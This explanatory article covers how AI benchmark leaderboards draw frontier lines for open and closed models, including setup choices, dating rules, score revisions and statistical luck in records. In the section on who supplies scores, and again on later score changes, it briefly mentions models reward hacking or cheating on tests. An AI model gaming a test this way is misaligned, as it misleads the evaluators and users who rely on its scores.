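# How AI benchmark leaderboards track the frontier for open and closed models

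## Benchmarks, leaderboards, and open and closed models

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a published table of models' scores on one or more benchmarks, which its maintainers update as new models come out. Many leaderboards also plot each model's score against its release date and draw a line showing the frontier, which is the best score any eligible model had reached by each date. The line steps up when a new model beats the previous best score and otherwise stays flat.

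Such charts often have two lines, one for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's services or partners, and one for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *AI Trends*, a page of charts from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has one chart that marks the "highest score to date" and another that compares open-weight models with proprietary ones.

### How a model gets its score

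*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a benchmark dataset as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of a model's performance. This definition fits the older benchmarks well, since most of them resemble exams. Many newer ones give the model tasks to carry out. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, the model works at a computer's command line, and automatic tests check whether it has completed the task.

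A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so whoever runs the benchmark must make several choices before there is anything to score. These choices make up the evaluation setup.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies the same prompting strategy for every model, with clear instructions and no worked examples. Access to tools varies by benchmark. Models get no tools on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, they can run commands and code on a sealed-off computer with no internet access, for up to 500 turns per task. The software that passes commands and results between a model and its tools is called a scaffold (or harness), and a poorly designed one can lower a good model's score.

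Scores also depend on reasoning effort. Many current models write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, and developers let users choose how much of it to pay for, so a single model can have several scores. The progress charts from Artificial Analysis show only each model's highest-scoring effort setting, which is reasonable for showing what is possible but not what people typically use. The length limit is 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) for models that answer directly, and whatever the developer allows for reasoning models.

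Finally, a model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each task more than once. The usual summary is pass@1, the share of all attempts that succeed:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k,

where each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and k counts every attempt on every task. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each, which makes 198 attempts, so a single lucky attempt is worth about half a percentage point. For one of its other tests the firm uses a much harsher rule, pass^5, which credits a task only if the model gets it right five times out of five. A model with an 80% chance on every attempt would score 80% under pass@1 and about 33% under pass^5, without being any better or worse.

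Some benchmarks grade mechanically, by comparing the answer with a stored one or running a test suite. Others have another language model grade the work against a list of criteria, which leaves more room for dispute. AA-Briefcase uses judge models from three developers to reduce the bias a judge may have toward work from its own model family.

A score applies to a model in a particular setup, so two leaderboards can correctly report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report scores as if they were capabilities, although the test questions may have been in a model's training data, and changes as trivial as new names in an arithmetic problem can shift results drastically. Private benchmarks are a partial defence, because their owners do not publish the questions and developers cannot easily train on them.

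### Four kinds of leaderboard

The simplest leaderboard ranks models on a single test. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, is a current example. Its tasks are office workflows that cross several simulated business applications, such as email, spreadsheets and a customer database. Zapier publishes a leaderboard for it, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 657 private tasks. In that version, a model's score on each task is the percentage of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any guardrail, meaning a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. The resulting score has a fairly precise meaning, but it covers only this narrow set of tasks.

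Arena ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. Visitors type whatever they like, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Votes cast after the models' names appear do not count. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. On the chess scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. A rating has no natural maximum and measures how much Arena's visitors like a model's replies to their own prompts, relative to the other models in the pool.

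A composite index combines several benchmark scores into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so a model that gains ten points there gains one point on the index. The weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and another firm could defend different ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, instead uses the benchmark scores to infer how much each benchmark should count towards its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

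The fourth kind measures task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the task length at which METR's statistical fit gives the model a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the model itself usually takes much less time. A model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

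The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and models have been getting too capable for them to measure well. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evidence in November. That update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

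### Who supplies the scores

METR and Artificial Analysis run the models themselves. This gives the cleanest comparisons, because one team makes all the setup choices, but it is slow. METR first tries a new model on a small development set to find a scaffold that suits it, then runs it six independent times on each task in the main set, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model earns credit by gaming the test instead of doing the task. The process typically takes at least one or two weeks. METR skips some models and tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. A flat stretch on its chart may therefore mean only that METR has not yet measured the newest model.

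Other leaderboards accept results from outside teams, which run the benchmark with their own scaffolds and submit the results. This brings in many more entries, but the maintainers have to decide how much to check. A result may also reflect the team's engineering as much as the model.

Developers also publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but they don't have to publish the bad ones. Epoch AI, which uses developers' reports for some of the older benchmarks in its index, accepts that these scores may be cherry-picked. It tries to reduce the problem by including its own test runs and scores from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well.

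Leaderboards also vary in how independent they are of AI developers. Arena gets its votes from the public, but it earns money by selling evaluations to companies, including AI developers, and it lets developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames. A model goes on the public leaderboard only if its developer chooses to release it and it meets Arena's requirements.

### Weights, and who holds them

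A language model is a very large calculation controlled by numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest models have billions of them, perhaps trillions. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. The trained weights are stored in a huge file that the developer can publish or keep private.

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set a fairly strict standard in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, requiring the developer to provide the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Open-weight models are often labelled "open-source" on leaderboards, though a developer can release weights without the training data or with a restrictive licence. The developer of a closed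 model keeps the weights private, and users send text to the developer's service, or to a partner's, and get text back.

Anyone who has stored a copy of an open-weight model can run exactly the same model years later, but old leaderboard results for closed models may be impossible to check. A closed model can change while its name stays the same, or be withdrawn. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

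A benchmark score for a closed service describes the whole product, which may include hidden instructions, content filters, web search, or more than one model. Evaluators can avoid this by running open weights directly. But very large models need powerful hardware, which evaluators often rent from a hosting company, and the host can introduce faults of its own. METR has to find a host that runs the model stably and correctly and will not retain METR's private tasks.

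### Papers with Code

Machine-learning researchers were familiar with charts of the best score over time well before chatbots brought them to public attention, largely because of a website named Papers with Code. It linked research papers to their code and collected the papers' results into tables, one for each combination of task, dataset and measure. Above each table, a plot showed the results by date, with a line joining the successive record holders. Researchers called the top entry "state of the art", and much of the field used the site to look it up. Most entries were results that research teams had reported in their own papers.

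Papers with Code held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards covering over 1,000 tasks, according to a count by its co-creator Robert Stojnic that Coursera cites. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025. The data remains public, but Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that the old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Codesota is promoting itself as the site's successor. In 2026 a Hugging Face engineer started rebuilding the site at a new address, using AI agents to extract results from papers and checking them by hand.

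### Who reads the charts

Forecasters use benchmark results to estimate how fast AI is improving. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra tried to predict the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model then stood at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra's median guess was 24 because recent progress might have been faster (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was itself very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Many people besides professional forecasters also follow METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of it.

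Governments also care about timing, because rules take years to write and officials want to know what AI models will be able to do when the rules take effect. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the METR chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which synthesizes the evidence on AI capabilities and risks. Officials also want to know which country is ahead. Artificial Analysis also charts progress by country, once for all models and once for open-weight models alone.

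Buyers usually care less about the top score than about finding the cheapest or fastest model that is good enough. The same firm tracks how cost and time per task fall over the years for models above a given level of ability. Buyers also need results for their own kind of work, because the model that leads overall may be weaker at it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the general ECI with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

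Security teams want to know what an attacker could do with AI, and general scores are a poor guide to that. Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which includes many hacking and defence benchmarks that the general index leaves out. The open-weight frontier may matter more to security teams than the closed one, even though it is usually lower. A developer can monitor how people use a closed model and cut off an account that misuses it, but can't do this for a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's machine.

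## The frontier as a running maximum

A frontier line is a running maximum, which is simple to compute, but it is harder to decide which models are eligible, which score to use for each model and which date to assign it. These choices differ between leaderboards, and changing any of them can add a record, remove one or move it by months.

### Definition and properties

Give each eligible model i a date dᵢ and a score sᵢ. The frontier at time t is

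F(t) = max { sᵢ : model i is eligible and dᵢ ≤ t },

which is the largest score among eligible models dated t or earlier. To draw the line, sort the models by date and go through them one at a time, keeping track of the highest score so far. A model that beats that score sets a record. Equalling it is not enough.

F never falls, because models join the pool as t increases and none leave it, and adding a score can't lower the maximum. A frontier chart therefore can't show models getting worse, which may sometimes happen. In a table of ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has 125.96 and the June 2023 version has 121.80. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 145.07 for its March 2025 version and 142.80 for its May 2025 version. These drops may be partly noise.

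F is flat between records. An accurate chart has horizontal stretches joined by vertical jumps, because a sloping line between two records would show scores that no model had yet reached.

Models that set no record also have no effect on F. Deleting them all from the table, or changing their scores to any values still short of a record, would leave the line unchanged. A leader with ten rivals a tenth of a point behind produces the same line as a leader with no serious rivals. The frontier doesn't measure how good a typical model is, or how many developers can build one near the top.

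The first eligible model always sets a record, however weak it is, so the left edge of a chart depends on where the maintainers chose to start. In a later analysis of how long each model held the lead, Epoch AI started from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 because its data on earlier models was too sparse. GPT-4 led for 352 days, by far the longest lead in the analysis. An earlier model could have led for longer, but Epoch thinks this is unlikely based on some provisional scores.

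Finally, the dates of the records depend only on the order of the scores. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the height of each step but not its date or the model that set it. This matters for an index like the ECI, whose units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

### Eight records on the ECI

Eight models set records in the May 2026 table from GPT-5 onwards. The last column gives the number of days until the next record.

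| Release date | Model | ECI | Step | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.00 | +1.87 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.21 | +0.21 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.45 | +3.24 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.19 | +0.74 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.89 | +1.70 | 14 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.63 | +0.74 | 14 |
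| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.73 | +1.10 | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 159.35 | +1.62 | still leading in late May |

The frontier on any date is the most recent record set on or before that date. On 1 January 2026, for instance, F was 154.19, the score GPT-5.2 Pro had set three weeks earlier. F rose 9.35 points in the 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and about a third of that rise came on one day in November.

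GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.21 points, but this still counts as a record because Epoch AI treats any higher estimated score as a change of leader, however small the margin. Epoch AI notes that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Claude Opus 4.7 did not raise F. Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026, and its score of 156.18 was the company's best up to then, but GPT-5.4 Pro already had 157.73, so F stayed at 157.73. Meta's Muse Spark, which scored 155.11 on 8 April, did not raise F either. The line is flat for the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, although two other companies released models within three points of the leader in that time.

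A model can even beat every earlier model and still not appear on the frontier line. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and it scored 155.28, above the existing record of 154.19. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day, and it scored 155.89. Because the table records only the day of release, the line goes straight from 154.19 to 155.89. A chart that used the hour of release might have shown Claude Opus 4.6 briefly in the lead.

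### Which date counts

A model has at least three plausible dates: when its developer announced it, when people outside the company could first use it, and when somebody tested it. Most frontier charts use a release date, but "release" can mean either the announcement or the start of outside access.

The choice of date makes a large difference for OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI's table lists its version release date as 16 April 2025 and its publication date as 20 December 2024, almost four months earlier. With the April date, the lead passes from o1 (142.83) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (145.07) in March and then to o3 (147.27), which holds it for 55 days until o3-pro overtakes it in June.

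Moving o3's date to December, without changing any scores, extends its lead from 55 days to 172. Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer sets a record, because a better model is already on the chart when it arrives. o1's lead, the second longest in Epoch's analysis at 98 days, shrinks to three days.

Updated versions of a model can cause larger errors. In September 2024, Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that scored 132.83. OpenAI's o1-mini had already reached 136.68 that month, so the new Gemini set no record. But the table gives this version a publication date of 15 February 2024, when Google first announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. A chart that used publication dates would therefore show the version seven months before its release and make it the leader until September. Epoch avoids this problem in its analysis of leaders by using each version's release date.

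A chart by release date shows how good the best model was at the time, as far as anyone can now tell. It is better for studying how fast models improved, because an evaluator's backlog doesn't distort it. Plotting the same scores by test date shows what people knew at the time, which is better for judging an old forecast or policy decision, since nobody could have taken account of a score that didn't exist yet.

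On a chart by release date, new results can also change earlier parts of the frontier. When an evaluator tests an older model, the score appears at the model's release date and may add a step there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, came out on 24 April 2026 and still had no ECI score in the May table. Its score in the next table was 149.73, well below the frontier, so it did not change the frontier. A model strong enough to set a record, tested with the same delay, would have added a step to a part of the chart that readers had already seen.

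### Which scores and models count

A chart needs a rule for choosing among a model's reasoning-effort settings. Plotting every setting produces the same frontier as plotting only each model's best-scoring one, because the frontier tracks only the highest score so far. Plotting only the default setting can lower the frontier, and can change which model leads if one developer sets a lower default effort than another.

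According to Aigazine, the ECI once scored a model's different settings separately and now takes each model's strongest result. In the May table, GPT-5.5 has 158.22 for both its no-reasoning and highest-effort entries. Under this rule, a model's combined score may be higher than any one setting would earn if its best results on different benchmarks come from different settings.

OpenAI's Pro models raise a similar question. These are enhanced versions of its ordinary models, and Epoch lists them as separate models with their own scores. Someone who wanted to track the models that most people use might leave them out. The May table would then give six records instead of eight:

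- GPT-5, 150.00
- Gemini 3 Pro, 153.45
- GPT-5.2, 153.72
- GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.89
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.63
- GPT-5.5, 158.22

The line would end 1.13 points lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would lead for nine weeks instead of two. If the chart left out models built mainly for coding, GPT-5.3 Codex would lose its record and Claude Opus 4.6 would become the leader on 5 February. Either rule is defensible, as long as the chart's maintainers state it and apply it consistently.

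If the scores stay the same, the line for a smaller pool of models can never be above the line for a larger pool that contains it. But changing the pool can increase or decrease the number of records. Adding a strong early model may erase several later records, as moving o3 to December erased Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Other eligibility rules exist for statistical reasons. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment to a common scale. Results outside that range give little information about exactly how capable a model is. The rule keeps poorly measured models off the chart, but it can delay a very strong one. A model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would have to wait until someone tested it on harder benchmarks.

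Many models on Epoch's list have no score. In May 2026 they included Grok 4 Heavy, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all from leading developers. One of them might have set a record, but the chart would not show it. The number of scored models has grown from 168 in Epoch's analysis of leaders to 264 now in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, with scores drawn from 59 benchmarks.

Unreleased models are a more serious omission. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The public frontier is therefore a lower bound on the best capability at a given date, because a company may have had a better model internally.

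A company's own measurements may not fill gaps in a public leaderboard. Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code to make an internal version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the internal and external data overlap too little for a direct comparison. Because the scales differ, plotting an internal Anthropic score on Epoch's public chart could create a false record or hide a real one.

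### Withdrawn models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and it took first place on the ECI, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5 and another model, Claude Mythos 5, after a directive from the US government.

Under the definition of F, the suspension changes nothing. The frontier is the best score that any eligible model has *reached*, and Fable 5 had reached it. This is sensible if the chart is about what developers know how to build, since they don't forget how when a service shuts down. It is misleading if the reader wants to know what is on offer. For that purpose the right quantity is

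A(t) = max { sᵢ : dᵢ ≤ t and people can still use model i at time t }.

A(t) can fall, and during the suspension it would have dropped back to GPT-5.5 Pro's score. Plotting A(t) requires a start date and an end date for each model, but the ECI table has no column for end dates. Open-weight models need a different rule, because downloaded copies keep working after the developer takes the files down.

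### Previews and unreleased models

Evaluators sometimes test a system that is never sold in the same form. OpenAI's o3 is again the best-known case. In December 2024, a preview version scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. OpenAI released a different version the following April, and it scored well below that.

If the chart tracks what developers have demonstrated, the preview counts and the line steps up in December. The step comes later if the chart includes only models that people can use. The ECI table's score of 147.27 belongs to the April version, so it would be a mistake to plot it at the December date, when a different system debuted.

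Epoch AI gives the early versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro the same scores and release dates as the models OpenAI later sold. Treating them as the same models is reasonable if they didn't change between the test and the launch, which outsiders usually can't check. The table also has a score for Llama 2-34B, which it marks as unreleased. That score, 104.33, was never close to the frontier, but it shows that a model can be in the table even if the public never had access to it.

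### Scores that change later

F never falls within one edition of the data, but the whole line can move between editions when evaluators find bugs, rerun tests or discover that a model cheated. ECI scores can also change because Epoch recalculates them all together when it adds new models and benchmarks.

Epoch published its analysis of leaders by early July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it. By then the scores had shifted:

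| Model | ECI in May | ECI in the later table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 | 155.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 | 157.91 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 161.29 |

In the May edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks. In the later edition it never led, because its revised score is below that of GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out two weeks earlier. The number of records falls from eight to seven, and the frontier on 20 February 2026 drops from 156.63 to 155.85, even though the models had not changed.

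Claude Fable 5 lost its record in the same way. The later table gives it 161.00, just under GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29, so Epoch AI names GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader. News reports that Anthropic had taken first place were accurate when published, but a chart drawn from the later table does not show that lead.

Epoch AI says that the ECI can fluctuate slightly, though rarely by enough to change the rankings much. A model can still lose its record, because the frontier depends only on the order of the top few models, whose scores often differ by less than a point. A small revision can therefore change the leader while barely affecting the rest of the table. Anyone citing a record should give the dates of both the index edition and the model. Maintainers also need to keep the scores of models that set no record, because one of them may take the lead after a correction.

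### Trend lines and averages

A running maximum traces the records exactly, while a trend line summarises them. Fitting a straight line to the eight ECI records by least squares gives a rise of about 1.2 points a month. The day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, this line stood at about 153.1, but the best model had scored 150.21. By 28 May 2026 the line had reached 160.6, higher than any model in the table had scored. Unlike a running maximum, a trend line can be extended to forecast future scores.

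An average of the top few models shows some progress that the frontier does not. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaged 156.55 on the ECI before Claude Opus 4.7 was released and 156.85 afterwards, although the release did not change the frontier. A single mistaken score also distorts an average less than a maximum.

The drawback is that someone has to decide what to average. The average of the top three models, regardless of developer, rose only from 156.83 to 156.85 on the same day, because Claude Opus 4.7 displaced the ordinary GPT-5.4, which had nearly the same score. Averaging over models also rewards a company for releasing several similar ones.

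### Price–performance frontiers

"Frontier" has another meaning in charts of price against performance. dodiesworld's *The LLM Pareto Frontier*, a hobbyist's interactive chart, puts a model on the frontier if no other model is both cheaper and smarter. Economists call this a Pareto frontier.

Suppose one model scores 140 and costs $1 per task, another scores 155 and costs $5, and a third scores 154 and costs $8. The first two are on the Pareto frontier because switching between them means either paying more or accepting a lower score. The third isn't, because the second scores higher and costs less. A running maximum would include the $1 model only if it came out before anything better, but the Pareto frontier includes it because it is cheap, even if it is years behind the best models.

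The running maximum and the price–performance frontier have the same mathematical form. A model is on the price–performance frontier if no cheaper model scored as high or higher, and it sets a record if no earlier model did. The two behave differently because a developer can change a model's price but not its release date. By cutting the price of an old model, a developer can put it on the price–performance frontier or remove a rival's model from it without releasing anything new. Artificial Analysis also draws Pareto lines for model size, plotting its Intelligence Index against the number of parameters.

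### "Frontier model" as a policy term

In policy, a "frontier model" is usually one of the most advanced models available, whether or not it ever held first place. Most people would call Claude Opus 4.7 a frontier model, although it never appeared on the ECI frontier. Legal definitions have to be more precise, and some use the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

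A model can exceed California's threshold without leading a leaderboard, and a leading model can fall below it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used about 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. Both estimates are above the threshold, but neither model ever led the ECI. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which had the top ECI score in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

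## How chance and repeated attempts create records

A frontier can rise even when models are not improving, because it tracks the highest score so far and every new entry is another chance for a lucky score. Developers can increase their chances of setting a record by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

### Records without progress

If progress stopped and every new model's score were an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution, the first model would still set a record because it has no predecessors. Exact ties would have zero probability, so exactly one of the first n models would have the highest score, and each would be equally likely to have it. The nth model would therefore have a 1/n chance of setting a record.

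Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records among n models:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Chance alone would produce an average of about 2.9 records among 10 models, 5.2 among 100 and 7.5 among 1,000, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Each doubling of the pool adds about 0.7 of a record.

Most of the lucky records come early. The first seven models account for about half of the 5.2 records expected from 100 models, and the last 50 for only 0.7. If models were not improving, the steps on a frontier chart would soon become rare.

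Comparing the number of records with the number expected by chance gives a rough test of whether a frontier reflects any progress. Yaroslav Bulatov's chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows 23 open-weight models, among 324 models, that beat every earlier open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Chance alone would produce about 6.4 such records, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so luck can't plausibly explain 23. Open models clearly improved, but the count doesn't show which records were lucky.

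### Test noise and the winner's curse

Even models of identical ability get different scores, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. Take ten models that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and test them on 200. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2 percentage points. Roughly a third of such scores will miss the true value by more than that.

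The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best of the ten models should therefore score about 75%, five points more than it deserves. The expected overstatement grows with the number of models and shrinks as the test gets longer:

| Equally good models | Overstatement with 200 questions | Overstatement with 800 questions |
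|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 7.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 8.1 points | 4.1 points |

This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that when candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error in its favor. An accurate score is even a disadvantage, because among ten equally good models, one whose score was exactly right would come first only if all nine others scored below their true ability, which happens about once in 500 contests.

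### Why shared questions matter

The table assumes that the models' errors are independent, as they would be if each model got its own 200 questions. But the models on a benchmark usually all answer the same questions. An easy set raises all the scores together, so it doesn't help any one model win. Luck helps a model win only when the others don't share it, as when the set happens to include many topics that model handles well.

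If the correlation between any two models' results on a question is ρ, the expected overstatement shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ten models and 200 questions, it falls from 5.0 points to 3.5 when ρ is 0.5, and to 1.6 when ρ is 0.9. Strong models often fail on the same hard questions, so the independent figures are best read as an upper limit. (They would be too low only if models tended to succeed where others fail.)

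Giving every model the same questions also has a drawback. If the questions happen to suit one model, they will suit it again when someone reruns the test. Rerunning averages out the model's variation between attempts, but only testing it on new questions can show that the old ones suited it.

### How much luck is in real leaderboards

The overstatement on a real leaderboard has to be estimated from its data, because the true correlation between models and the true differences in their ability are unknown. In *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for 14 benchmarks from five families, covering software engineering, customer service, instruction following and general chat. Their method is called RULER, for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report.

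RULER starts from a table with one row per task and one column per leaderboard entry, and then repeats a small experiment thousands of times:

1. Draw some of the rows at random, with replacement. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the default is 268 rows. Each row keeps every entry's result on that task, so the correlations between entries survive.
2. Rank the entries on the drawn rows alone.
3. Take the entry that came first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn rows. The difference is an estimate of how much luck helped it win.
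4. Average these differences over all the draws, and scale the average down, because a small sample is noisier than the full benchmark.

The result is the correction for first place, and the same procedure gives a correction for every other rank. Drawing fewer rows than the benchmark contains matters because the standard bootstrap, which draws as many rows as there are tasks, tends to treat the observed gaps between nearly tied entries as real. Smaller draws are noisy enough to change the order of those entries. In a simulation with known true scores, RULER removed about 85% of the winner's average overstatement, compared with 68% for the standard bootstrap.

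The draws also show how often each entry lands at each rank. RULER uses this to give each entry a range of plausible ranks, and puts neighbouring entries in one tier if all their ranges share at least one rank. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
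| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

Across the 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceed one point. Short benchmarks need the largest corrections, as the standard-error formula would suggest. In 12 of the 14, the top tier has more than one entry. Xu and colleagues estimate that halving the overstatement in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

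SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs from 12 software projects. Its two tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry did so in 26.4%. Both leaders and another of the top seven entries ran the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, in different scaffolds. A popular model can therefore get several chances at a record on a leaderboard that accepts outside submissions.

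During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points that RULER attributes to luck in the latest top score. Those seven records could still be genuine, because each had to beat a previous record that luck had also inflated. But a rise of half a point on this benchmark is weak evidence that anything improved.

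### How far to trust the corrections

To check RULER on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Winners scored 2.38 points lower on the second half, on average across the benchmarks. RULER's correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. The correction works well on average, but it doesn't show how lucky a particular winner was. In the simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the typical error in the winner's score only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

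The correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified is about 1.1 points with the default sample size but up to 1.9 with smaller ones. (The figure of 0.9 is an average over the two tied places.) RULER also assumes that tasks are independent, although bugs from the same software project may have a lot in common. Letting tasks from the same project vary together hardly changed the correction but shrank the top tier from 13 entries to four. The size of the overstatement therefore seems more reliable than the list of entries that might be best.

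RULER can overcorrect when one entry is far ahead. In a simulated contest between two models whose true scores differed by ten points, the winner's score was overstated by less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18.

RULER measures only the luck from the choice of tasks. It uses each entry's recorded answers, so it doesn't include variation between runs. It also doesn't correct for training on the test questions or for developers who publish only their best results. A private benchmark prevents some of these problems, but its scores depend on luck in the choice of tasks just as much as those of a public benchmark of the same size.

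### Why a false record lasts

More data reduces the effect of one bad measurement on most statistics, but not on a running maximum, which later scores can raise but never lower.

Suppose the frontier is correctly at 70, and a new model no better than the old leader scores 75 by luck. Over the next year, developers release models with true scores of 71, 73 and 74, and each is measured accurately. None of them sets a record, although all three would have without the lucky score. The chart shows a sudden jump followed by a year without progress, when progress was actually steady.

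Bad luck distorts the chart less than good luck does. If the record is 70 and a model that deserves 75 scores only 69, the chart misses a real advance, but any later model that scores above 70 will start to correct it. A score that is too high stays on the chart until models' real ability catches up.

Retesting the leader helps correct for luck only if the new score replaces the old one. Keeping the higher of the two gives the model another chance at a lucky score.

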